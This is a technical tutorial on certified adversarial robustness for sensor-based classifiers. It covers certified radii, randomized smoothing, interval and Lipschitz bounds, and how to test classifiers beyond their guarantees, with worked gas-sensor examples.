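# Testing certified sensor classifiers beyond their certified radius

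## What a certified radius guarantees

A certified radius is a distance around a particular input within which a classifier's answer is mathematically proven not to change. The notion comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a trained model misclassify them. Designers of early defences only tested them against the attacks they knew of, and reported that a model was robust when those attacks failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) recounts how stronger attacks later defeated most of these defences.

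A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness because the search may have missed an alteration that works. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked an image of a handwritten eight with 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points, and the network still classified it correctly. An exhaustive search then found an alteration within the same size limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

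A certificate replaces the search for adversarial examples with a theorem. Most of the theory was developed for images, but none of it depends on pixels, and it has since been applied to sensor data. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) applies it to time series, and *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) applies it to gas spectra.

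### Readings, perturbations and norms

A sensor-based classifier takes a physical measurement and returns a class. For example, it might identify a gas from an absorbance spectrum or label a window of accelerometer readings as "walking". The classifier is a function f from lists of d numbers to a finite set of classes, where d is the number of readings. A spectrum sampled at 1,000 wavelengths has d = 1,000, and two seconds of data from a three-axis accelerometer sampling each axis 50 times a second has d = 300.

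A perturbation δ is a list of d changes, one for each reading, so that the classifier receives x + δ instead of x. It is adversarial when someone has chosen it to change the class. A norm measures the perturbation's size by turning the d changes into a single number. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one reading.

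The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can rank perturbations differently even with three readings. The perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0) has an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.04. The perturbation (0.03, 0.03, 0.03) is larger under ℓ2, at about 0.052, but smaller under ℓ∞, at 0.03. The disagreement grows with the number of readings, d, because a change of equal size on every reading has an ℓ2 norm √d times its ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 around a 1,000-reading spectrum therefore covers an error of 0.5 on a single reading, but only about 0.016 on all of them at once. For this reason, a radius can't be interpreted without its norm. The perturbation budget, which is the largest change that a tester allows the attacker, also needs a stated norm, as well as a stated point in the signal chain, because scaling the readings changes the numbers.

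Some classifiers are simple enough to certify by hand. Suppose a toy gas sensor produces the readings x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.9), and the classifier computes the score s = x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ and answers "methane" when s is positive and "ethane" otherwise. Here s = 1.0, so the answer is methane. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the answer moves x against the weights (1, −2, 1) until s reaches zero, a distance of 1.0/√6, or about 0.408. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes it shifts every reading by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers s. Each unit of shift lowers s by 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so s reaches zero at a shift of 0.25.

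Deep networks have no such closed form. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that deciding whether a common type of network keeps its answer within a given distance is NP-complete, which in practice rules out exact answers for networks of useful size. Most methods therefore compute a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. The certified radius R(x) is such a bound. No perturbation smaller than R(x) changes the answer at x, but the actual distance to the boundary may be much larger.

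The certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the gas in the toy example was actually ethane, the certificate guarantees only that the classifier will keep answering methane throughout the neighbourhood. The usual summary figure is therefore certified accuracy at r, the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. It can never exceed the true robust accuracy at r, the share of inputs that no perturbation within r can make the model misclassify.

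### A radius for each input, or a proof at one size

Brau and colleagues distinguish certification from verification. A certification procedure takes an input and returns a radius. A verification procedure takes an input and a chosen size ε, and returns either a proof that the answer cannot change within ε or "unknown". Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz bounds naturally give a radius for each input. Interval bounds give a proof at a fixed ε, which the tester must attempt separately for every input.

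A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a model's scores can change. If the list of class scores moves by at most L for each unit of ℓ2 distance in the input, the gap between the top two scores can shrink by at most √2·L per unit. Dividing the gap by √2·L therefore gives a certified radius. With scores of 4.1 and 2.7 and L = 1, the radius is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. This calculation takes only one run of the model, but it is difficult to find a value of L that is both valid and small enough to be useful. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid bound, but it is usually far too large for a network trained in the ordinary way. With L = 10, the same scores would certify a radius of less than 0.1. Designers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is at most 1 and train them to produce wide gaps.

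Certifying a radius requires an upper bound on L, and an estimate is not enough. In *Lipschitz-based robustness estimation for hyperdimensional learning*, Yeung, Barkam and colleagues (2025) derive the two-class version of this radius for models that encode inputs as very long vectors. They note that searching for the steepest slope usually finds only a local maximum. If the model is steeper elsewhere, a radius calculated from that maximum guarantees nothing. Anyone auditing a Lipschitz certificate should therefore ask how its supplier obtained L.

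Interval bound propagation tracks how far a perturbation can move a network's outputs. Each reading may lie anywhere between x − ε and x + ε, so the possible inputs form an ℓ∞ box, which the method passes through the network layer by layer. A linear layer with weights W transforms the centre of the box as it would any input and changes the half-width from r to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. If an activation function never decreases, the method applies it to both ends of each interval. The proof succeeds if the lower bound on the predicted class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score.

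In the toy sensor, ε = 0.1 gives a half-width of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so s lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and the proof succeeds. At ε = 0.3 the interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2 and the proof fails. With a single linear score, an attacker can reach the lower end of the interval, so the failed proof reflects a real vulnerability. In a deeper network, the box also includes combinations of values that no input can produce, so the proof may fail only because the bound is loose.

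Gowal and colleagues trained networks to keep the box tight, then checked them with a slower exact solver. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they reported verified error rates of 2.23% at ε = 0.1 and 8.05% at ε = 0.3. If the solver didn't finish an image within ten minutes, they used a looser method, and if that also failed, they counted the image as attackable. A verified error rate can therefore include both real failures and images whose proofs were never completed. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) accordingly treats the share of inputs that pass the interval check as a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

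A test beyond the bound means something different for each of the two forms of guarantee. Suppose three spectra have certified radii of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.1, and an attacker has a budget of 0.5. The attacker can go outside the guarantee only for the first spectrum. An attack on either of the others only checks the proof and should fail. With an interval proof at ε = 0.1, every input that passed has the same bound, so a perturbation of 0.12 is outside the guarantee for all of them. An input that did not pass has no guarantee, even against a perturbation of 0.01. The tester can also run the verifier again at 0.12 and may get another proof, so ε is not necessarily the limit of what is provable.

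A tester can convert between a certified radius and a check at a chosen ε. Repeating an exact verification at larger and smaller ε narrows down the radius for a single input. In the opposite direction, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) uses Lipschitz constants to check robustness at a chosen ε. The form that matters for a test is the one in which the supplier states the guarantee.

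All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples inside the computed radius by only a rounding error. When they also measured the perturbation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, they succeeded more than half the time on random linear classifiers and up to 15% of the time on a neural network. A stricter measurement lowered these rates, but not to zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius doesn't work in general, because the size of the error depends on the model and the data. They instead propose computing the radius with interval arithmetic that always rounds in the safe direction. A tester who finds an adversarial example just inside a certified radius should check for rounding error before doubting the proof.

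### How randomized smoothing computes a radius

Randomized smoothing is the usual choice for large models because it works without knowledge of the network's layers. It builds a smoothed classifier g from any existing model, called the base classifier f. To classify an input x, g makes many copies of x, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every reading in each copy, and returns the class that f gives most often. The designer fixes σ in advance and uses the same value for every input.

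The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a 1,000-reading spectrum with σ = 0.25, a typical draw of noise has an ℓ2 length of about 7.9, while the certified radii at that σ stay below 1 in practice. A small deliberate shift therefore barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it has little effect on the vote.

Cohen and colleagues turned this intuition into a formula. Let pA be the probability that f gives the winning class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer is then constant within the ℓ2 radius

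R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, and the value grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. The formula still holds with a lower bound for pA and an upper bound for pB, which can only make R smaller. Setting pB to 1 − pA, the largest probability the runner-up could have, reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

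The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Moving the input by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. All one knows about f is that it assigns class A to a share pA of the original cloud, so the task is to find how small that share could become after the move. In the worst case, f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the cloud moves directly towards it. The boundary starts Φ⁻¹(pA) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the move reduces that distance by ‖δ‖/σ, so the new share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). The vote shares alone do not guarantee any larger radius.

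The toy sensor can be used to check the formula because its boundary is flat. With σ = 0.25, the sensor classifies about 95% of the noisy copies as methane, and the formula gives 0.408, the same distance found by hand.

A larger σ increases every radius in proportion, but it also obscures the signal. When Cohen and colleagues raised σ from 0.25 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 77% to 47%, while certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 rose from zero to 22%. *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* describes the same trade-off for gas spectra.

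### From votes to a bound

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it by counting votes. In the standard procedure, it first classifies a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, and takes the most frequent class as the candidate. It then draws a fresh, much larger batch of N copies and counts the votes for that candidate. Reusing the first batch would overstate the candidate's support, because those votes were used to select it.

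The raw share of votes might exceed pA by chance, so the procedure replaces it with a lower confidence bound, usually the Clopper-Pearson bound (1934). Given k votes out of N, this bound is the value of p at which k or more votes would occur with probability α. Here α is the allowed probability that the bound exceeds the true pA. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, gives α = 0.001 and N = 100,000 as standard practice.

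The correction can more than halve the radius. If the classifier labels 80 of 100 noisy copies as methane, the raw share would give R = σΦ⁻¹(0.8), or 0.84σ. At α = 0.001, however, the lower bound on pA is only 0.654, so the certified radius is about 0.395σ.

When the lower bound is one half or less, the formula yields no positive radius and the procedure abstains from certifying. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, the candidate needs at least 66 votes to avoid abstention. Some abstentions occur only because the procedure sets pB to 1 − pA. If the true shares were 45% for the winner and 10% for the runner-up, with the rest scattered, the full formula would give a radius of about 0.58σ, while this shortcut gives none. Cohen and colleagues accepted the shortcut because in their experiments the losing votes mostly went to a single runner-up. It would reduce the certified radius more for a gas classifier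 that spreads its errors over a dozen similar compounds.

The prediction procedure, which returns a class but no radius, can also abstain. It compares the counts for the top two classes and returns the winner only if a fair coin would rarely produce a split that uneven. It was tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, it abstained on 12% of the images when it used 100 copies of each, 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000.

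The proof covers the ideal smoothed classifier, which counts infinitely many votes. A deployed system counts a few hundred or a few thousand. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius may still push the vote close to a tie, making the system abstain often. These abstentions do not contradict the certificate, but for a gas alarm they may matter nearly as much as wrong answers.

The failure probability applies to each input separately. If someone certifies 10,000 spectra at α = 0.001, up to ten of the certificates may be wrong on average. Cohen and colleagues corrected for this on 500 ImageNet images and found the corrected and uncorrected curves of certified accuracy almost indistinguishable. Drawing more votes after an unsatisfactory radius is a more serious problem because, as Voráček points out, the first run has already used all of α. A developer who repeats the ordinary procedure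 and keeps the largest radius can therefore no longer claim 99.9% confidence in it. Voráček proposes confidence sequences, which are bounds that remain valid however long the sampling continues.

### The ceiling set by sampling

Sampling also puts a hard upper limit on R. The best result a certifier can hope for is that all N noisy copies vote for the same class. If the true probability is p, this happens with probability p^N. The Clopper–Pearson bound is then the p for which p^N = α, which is α^(1/N), and the radius cannot exceed

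R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

For N = 1,000 and α = 0.001, the bound on pA is 0.9931 and the ceiling is 2.46σ. Using 100,000 copies raises the ceiling only to 3.81σ. The table compares the radius at α = 0.001 for a unanimous vote with the radius when the winning class gets 80% of the votes.

| Noisy copies, N | Radius with 80% of the votes | Radius with all the votes (ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.395σ | 1.50σ |
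| 1,000 | 0.70σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.80σ | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.83σ | 3.81σ |

Extra copies soon stop helping an input with a divided vote, whose radius can never pass 0.84σ. They keep helping an input with a unanimous vote, but the number needed for each further increase in radius rises steeply. Cohen and colleagues estimated that certifying 4σ takes roughly 100,000 copies; solving the formula gives about 218,000. Their ImageNet model took 110 seconds to certify a single image with 100,000 copies. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that using ten to a hundred times fewer copies commonly shrinks the radius by about 20%. The largest radius that can be certified falls by 35% between 100,000 copies and 1,000, so the inputs with the firmest votes lose the most.

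In published curves, certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero at the ceiling. With σ = 0.50 and 100,000 copies, the ceiling is 1.9, and the certified accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet model falls from 29% at radius 1.5 to zero at radius 2.0. (The summary table at the front of their paper lists 19% at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.50, but that radius is above the ceiling, and the detailed results list the figure under σ = 1.00.) Voráček attributes the drop to the standard bound, which is conservative when nearly every vote agrees, and his randomized version of the bound certifies somewhat more there.

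The drop to zero does not show how the classifier behaves at that distance. A classifier that answered "methane" to every input would give the same answer under any perturbation, but with 100,000 noisy copies at α = 0.001 its certified radius would still be only 3.81σ.

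## Why test outside the guarantee

A certified radius may be much smaller than the perturbation needed to change a classifier's answer. In the extreme case, a classifier answers "methane" to everything, and no perturbation changes its answer. For a correctly classified input x, let D(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it. The certified radius is a lower bound on D(x), and a successful attack provides an upper bound because it finds a perturbation that changes the answer. If a spectrum has a certified radius of 0.30 and an attack succeeds with a perturbation of 0.45, D(x) is between 0.30 and 0.45. Attacks inside the radius should all fail, so only attacks outside it can provide an upper bound.

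*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) uses a model's slope and curvature to derive both bounds on D(x), the distance from x to the decision boundary. Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by a margin m, the margin's gradient at x has ℓ2 length G, and this gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. A perturbation of size ε leaves a margin of at least m − Gε − Lε²/2 in any direction, and at most m − Gε + Lε²/2 if it points straight down the gradient. D(x) therefore lies between the values of ε at which these two expressions first reach zero. With m = 1, G = 2 and L = 1, the limits are √6 − 2, or about 0.449, and 2 − √2, or about 0.586. In a linear model, L is zero and both limits equal m/G. The upper limit exists only when G² is at least 2Lm, and an overestimate of L easily breaks this condition, so testers usually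 have to find the upper bound by running an attack.

### The order of the three accuracies

The bounds on distance become bounds on accuracy when a tester fixes a budget r and counts inputs. The correctly classified inputs with R(x) ≥ r are all truly robust at r. Every truly robust input also survives whatever attack the tester runs, because the attack only tries perturbations within the budget. As shares of all test inputs, this gives

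certified accuracy at r ≤ true robust accuracy at r ≤ accuracy under attack at r.

A classifier's true robust accuracy usually can't be computed, so *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) treats its accuracy under attack as an upper bound, which a stronger attack brings closer to the true figure.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 180 of the 200 spectra in a test set, and 110 of those 180 have certified radii of at least 0.5. An attack with a budget of 0.5 causes the model to misclassify 40 of the other 70, leaving 140 classified correctly. Certified accuracy is 55% and accuracy under attack is 70%, so the true robust accuracy is between 55% and 70%. The certification gap is 15 percentage points, or 30 spectra that the certifier could not prove safe and the attack could not get misclassified. Entesari and colleagues define this gap as the probability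 that the budget falls between an input's certified radius and its attack radius. A better attack can lower the 70% and a better certifier can raise the 55%, but certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under attack.

This ordering holds at every budget, provided that both measurements use the same model, test inputs, norm and denominator. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares attack results with certified accuracy for a smoothed classifier of network traffic without meeting all of these conditions. The survival rate under attack exceeded certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. However, the attack budget was in ℓ∞ and the certified radius in ℓ2, and the survival rate was a share of the correctly classified inputs rather than of all inputs. The paper acknowledges both differences and calls the comparison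 a consistency check.

Reporting accuracy under attack as a share of correctly classified inputs, rather than of all inputs, can hide a fault. If a model classifies 80% of inputs correctly and an attack breaks a quarter of those, it keeps 75% of the correctly classified inputs but only 60% of all inputs. If its certified accuracy is 65% of all inputs, the attack must have broken some certified inputs, but comparing the 65% with the 75% would miss this. Accuracy under attack can also fall below certified accuracy without any fault if the attack and the certificate use different norms. For example, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 allows every perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 0.5, along with many larger ones that an ℓ2 certificate at that radius doesn't cover.

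For randomized smoothing, the ordering only holds up to the failure probability α. The correction that Cohen and colleagues applied to their ImageNet results allows for this. If a share q of m test inputs receive a correct certificate at r, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the share that really are correct and robust at r is at least

[q − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

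With 500 inputs and α = ρ = 0.001, a measured certified accuracy of 49% falls to about 48% after correcting for certificates that could be wrong by chance. If an attack breaks one certificate in 500, the cause may therefore be an unlucky draw of the noise, but twenty broken certificates point to a fault.

Abstentions can also push accuracy under attack below certified accuracy, even when every certificate is valid. This can happen when a deployed smoothed classifier abstains inside the certified radius and the tester counts those abstentions as errors.

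### What the tightness theorem proves

Cohen and colleagues prove that their certified radius, R, is tight. Suppose that, on noisy copies of x, the base classifier returns class A with probability at least pA and each other class with probability at most pB, where pA + pB ≤ 1. Then for any perturbation δ with ℓ2 norm greater than R, some base classifier satisfies the same bounds at x, but its smoothed version does not return A at x + δ. That base classifier may not be the one being tested, so tightness does not mean that the tested classifier fails just beyond R.

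For any perturbation δ larger than the certified radius R, the theorem shows that there is a classifier whose smoothed prediction changes under δ. This is the worst-case classifier from the proof of the radius. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ, so a perturbation in another direction requires a different classifier. The existence of these classifiers means that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone. But the network under test need not resemble any of them, so a tester who finds no adversarial example at 1.1R has not contradicted the theorem.

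Showing that a particular model fails just outside R requires finding a perturbation that makes that model fail. Cohen and colleagues prove that one exists for two-class linear classifiers, and they note that this is a different sense of "tight".

Jin and colleagues call a certificate sound if no perturbation within the radius changes the answer, and complete if some perturbation does so at every larger radius. They require every certificate to be sound, but treat completeness as optional. Since soundness covers only perturbations within the radius, a successful attack outside it doesn't reveal a fault. A successful attack inside the radius does reveal one, such as a rounding error or a mistake in the code, unless the certificate is one of the rare ones that α allows to be wrong.

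### Same votes, different distances

When the decision boundary is flat, failure begins at the certified radius R. Smoothing leaves every prediction of the toy gas sensor classifier unchanged, so its certified radius of 0.408 is exact. A perturbation of size 0.41 in the direction opposite the weights lowers the score from 1.0 to about −0.004 and changes the prediction to ethane.

The direction still matters, because a perturbation in the opposite direction raises the score and so never changes the answer, however large it is. At twice the certified radius, a quarter of all directions change the toy sensor's answer, but almost none change the answer of a linear classifier with 1,000 readings. Testing such a classifier with random noise of size 2R would make it look robust, even though an attacker could change its answer with a perturbation just larger than R.

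In practice, the reported radius is slightly smaller than the true radius even for a linear classifier, because the certifier has to estimate the votes. With σ = 0.25, 1,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, a typical run would certify the toy sensor to a radius of about 0.36.

Other boundaries leave a gap that no amount of sampling can close. Suppose the base classifier looks at a single reading, z, and answers A only when z lies between −a and a. A vibration monitor that answers "normal" while a displacement stays within limits works this way. At z = 0, class A gets a share 2Φ(a/σ) − 1 of the votes. After a shift of δ, its share is

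Φ((a − δ)/σ) − Φ((−a − δ)/σ),

and the smoothed classifier changes its answer when this falls below one half. With a = 2σ, A starts with 95.4% of the votes. The certified radius is 1.69σ, but the answer changes only at 2.00σ. With a = σ, A starts with 68.3%, the certified radius is 0.475σ and the answer changes at 0.933σ, almost twice as far out.

The radius is too small because the formula has to allow for the worst case, in which all the votes against A come from the side the attacker moves towards. Here, half come from the other side. As the cloud of noisy copies shifts to the right, some copies leave the interval at a, but others enter it at −a and partly make up for the lost votes.

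Cohen and colleagues also construct a case in which the smoothed classifier's answer never changes, although its certified radius can be made arbitrarily small. The base classifier answers B in a narrow band around z = 0 and A everywhere else. When the input is at z = 0, most of its noisy copies fall outside the band, so A wins the vote. If the input shifts away from z = 0, fewer copies fall inside the band and A's majority grows.

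The band in the table is chosen so that A gets 68.3% of the votes, as in the interval example with a = σ. The table also includes a linear classifier that gives A the same share.

| Base classifier answers A when | Votes for A at z = 0 | Certified radius | Answer changes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| z is below 0.475σ | 68.3% | 0.475σ | 0.475σ |
| z is between −σ and σ | 68.3% | 0.475σ | 0.933σ |
| z is below −0.409σ or above 0.409σ | 68.3% | 0.475σ | never |

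The certifier gets the same votes in all three cases, so it has to report the same radius. An attack with a budget greater than 0.475σ can have different results in each case.

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, examine how much the usual certificate loses in this way by comparing it with a "perfect certificate" that uses full knowledge of the base classifier. For uniform noise and cone-shaped boundaries, they prove that the loss increases as the cone becomes sharper. For the sharpest cones, the loss approaches its maximum as the number of readings grows.

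They also devised a check for real models. If spreading the noise more widely increases the winning class's share of the votes, as it does for the last classifier in the table, the certificate at that input can't be the best possible. On CIFAR-10, nearly half of the correctly classified images showed this increase. The check used uniform noise, so it doesn't show how much a Gaussian certificate could be enlarged, but it suggests that trained networks often have boundaries unlike the linear worst case.

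### What the test can tell you

For a single input, a tester can measure how conservative the certificate is by finding the smallest perturbation they can that changes the classifier's answer and dividing its size by the certified radius, R(x). A result of 1.5 means that D(x), the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, is at most 1.5 times R(x). Cohen and colleagues attacked their ImageNet classifier at 1.5 and 2 times each image's radius to test how conservative its certificates were. Because neural networks are not linear, they could not work out from the theory how far beyond R the answers would hold.

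A certification gap can be wide because there were too few noisy copies, because the model does not resemble the worst case, or because the attack was weak, and the size of the gap doesn't show which. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, attribute part of the gap to the smoothness of networks trained with noise. A gently sloping model can't change its votes quickly, but the standard formula doesn't use the slope. For one 110-layer network, training with noise of σ = 0.50 reduced the estimated slope around the test inputs from 235 to 19.

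On another network, a radius that accounted for the estimated slope came closer to the accuracy under attack. However, Delattre and colleagues used a 40-step gradient attack that did not target the smoothed classifier directly, and they acknowledge that it probably overstated the model's robustness. Some of the gap they set out to explain may therefore have come from the attack.

The attack itself also needs testing, which is possible only outside the radius. Inside the radius, a working attack and a broken one should give the same result, because both fail on every certified input. A tester who had reversed a sign in the gradient would see perfect robustness and might take it as confirmation. Outside the radius, if the budget is large enough to turn one recorded spectrum into another that the model assigns to a different class, a successful perturbation must exist, so an attack that never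 finds one at that budget is faulty.

An attack that fools a model on some inputs may still miss others that a stronger attack would find. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) ran several attacks on the same models and reported each result as an upper bound on robust accuracy. On one MNIST model trained with adversarial examples, the bound from a standard gradient attack was over 22 percentage points higher than the bound from the paper's own attack. A tester who used only the gradient attack would have overestimated the model's robust accuracy by at least that much.

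Anyone deciding whether to install a classifier also needs to know how it fails. The sensor and its surroundings limit an attacker, but R(x) does not, and an attack may well exceed the radius. A gas alarm under such an attack might confuse methane with ethane, abstain or report clean air. Reporting clean air is far more dangerous than confusing two flammable gases, but certified accuracy treats the two errors alike. It also doesn't show whether accuracy declines gradually as the attack budget grows or collapses just past the radius.

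### Two ways to misread the results

A certificate covers only perturbations within its radius. If a supplier certifies an input to a radius of 0.5 and the model withstands every perturbation below that size, the supplier has kept the promise, even if the model fails at 0.6. Such a failure is not evidence against the proof, and a test report that presents it as a defeat of the certificate is misleading. There would be little reason to test beyond the radius if no attacker could exceed the radius of any input.

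A single attack budget is usually outside the guarantee for some inputs. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet model classified 67% of the images correctly and certified 49% at a radius of 0.5. For 18% of the images, therefore, the model is correct without an attack but has no guarantee against an attacker with a budget of 0.5. Attacking those images is the practical way to find out how many are vulnerable, because the certificates do not cover them at that radius.

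A test outside the certified radius R shows only that a particular attack failed, so it does not extend the guarantee. If 95% of the certified inputs withstand an attack at 2R, the model may still not be robust at 2R on those inputs, because a different attack, or the same one with more steps or restarts, could break them. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) draws the same distinction between verified accuracy, which is a lower bound on accuracy against any adversary who respects the norm limit, and accuracy under a fixed set of attacks, which covers only those attacks. Gowal and colleagues give the example of a handwritten eight that survived every gradient attack but not an exhaustive search.

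Testing more inputs gives a more precise estimate of how often the attack fails, but it can't reveal a perturbation that the attack cannot find.

A developer who wants a larger guarantee needs another proof. Ettedgui and colleagues show that probing the base classifier with additional noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as desired to the perfect one, without changing the smoothed classifier or its accuracy. In general, the number of distributions their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of readings, although prior knowledge of the boundary can reduce it. The slope-adjusted radii of Delattre and colleagues require less computation, but they depend on an estimated slope. They may help explain why a model's predictions hold beyond R, but they do not certify that the predictions will hold.

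## Choosing perturbation sizes for a sensor

The tester has to choose where to perturb a measurement before choosing any sizes, because the measurement passes through several stages before it reaches the classifier and someone could alter it at any of them. In a gas sensor that shines a laser through a sample onto a detector, for example, an attacker could release another gas into the beam, add a voltage to the cable that carries the detector's signal, or edit the normalised numbers before the classifier receives them. A budget of 0.5 could therefore be a concentration, a voltage or a number without units, depending on the stage.

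### Where the perturbation enters

A certificate only covers perturbations at the stage where its supplier defined them, which for randomized smoothing is the stage where the certifier adds the noise. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) smoothed sound classifiers by adding noise either to the recorded waveform or to its log-mel spectrogram, which lists the loudness in each frequency band over time. On a set of environmental sounds with σ = 0.02, the waveform version classified 65.53% of the clips correctly with a positive certified radius, and the spectrogram version 68.42%. The spectrogram is a nonlinear function of the waveform and has no inverse, so a radius around the spectrogram does not translate directly into a radius around the waveform. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that the spectrogram version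 resists changes to the sound better.

If the certifier adds noise before normalisation, the normalisation step is part of the base classifier, and the radius is in the units of the raw signal. If it adds noise after normalisation, the radius is in normalised units, and the tester has to convert it to raw units before applying it to the instrument.

To check the certificate, the tester should attack at the stage where the supplier defined the perturbation. To find out what an attacker could do to the instrument, the tester should alter the raw signal and run it through all the preprocessing. An attack on the normalised input can find failures that would never occur in practice.

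In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) test a classifier that helps operators at CERN align crystals that steer stray particles out of the Large Hadron Collider's beam. The classifier reads windows of signal from two beam-loss monitors. The software rescales each channel of each window to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then pads it with zeros to 630 samples. An attack on the rescaled input might alter the padding or change the window's mean, which no signal from the monitors could do. Fink and colleagues therefore added the preprocessing to the model as an extra layer so that standard attacks could work on the raw signal. They used attacks rather than formal proofs because rescaling each window by its own statistics involves operations that verifiers can handle only with special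 approximations.

### Converting a radius to instrument units

If the software subtracts a constant b from every reading v and divides the result by a fixed scale s, a perturbation δ in v changes the normalised reading by δ/s. A certified radius R after normalisation therefore corresponds to sR before it. For absorbance readings with s = 0.8, a certified radius of 0.5 covers ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.4 absorbance units.

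Motion sensors often need a separate scale for each type of reading. Suppose the software divides accelerations by 3 m/s² and rotation rates by 0.4 rad/s. A certified radius of 0.5 then covers an ℓ2 perturbation of up to 1.5 m/s² if only the accelerometer readings change, or 0.2 rad/s if only the gyroscope readings change. If an attacker changes the accelerometer readings by a and the gyroscope readings by g, the certificate applies only when (a/3)² + (g/0.4)² is below 0.25. Changing them by 1.5 m/s² and 0.2 rad/s together would give a normalised perturbation of 0.71, which is outside the radius.

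*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that separate certificates for a discrete input, such as text, and a continuous one, such as an image, do not generally combine into a joint certificate. The same problem can arise with two continuous sensors. If an alarm stays silent while 1 − a − b is positive, and the sensor readings a and b both start at 0, it tolerates a change of 0.9 in either reading alone but not a change of 0.6 in both. A system that combines a camera with lidar therefore needs a certificate for joint changes, even if the supplier has certified each input separately.

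Converting absorbance back to voltage is more complicated because the relationship is logarithmic. Absorbance is −log₁₀(V/V₀), where V is the detector voltage with the gas present and V₀ is the voltage without it. If V₀ is 1 volt, a drop of 0.01 volts raises the absorbance by about 0.004 at a wavelength the gas doesn't absorb. At a wavelength where only a tenth of the light gets through, the same drop raises it by about 0.046. An attacker who can change the voltage therefore has the most influence at the wavelengths the gas absorbs most strongly.

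Some pipelines divide each recording by its own maximum. No single factor then converts the radius between normalised and raw units, because a perturbation can change the maximum as well as the readings. Suppose a recording has 1,000 readings, all equal to 1.0, and an attacker raises one of them to 1.1. Dividing by the new maximum lowers the other 999 readings to 0.909. The raw perturbation has an ℓ2 size of 0.1, but the normalised one has a size of 2.9. If the attacker instead doubles every reading, the raw perturbation has a size of 31.6 and the normalised recording does not change.

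A tester can still derive a safe radius in raw units, although it may be very small. Let m be the recording's maximum, which must be positive, and let q be its ℓ2 length divided by m. A raw perturbation of size t, where t is less than m, cannot reduce the maximum below m − t, so it moves the normalised recording by at most t(1 + q)/(m − t). This is less than R whenever

t < Rm/(1 + q + R).

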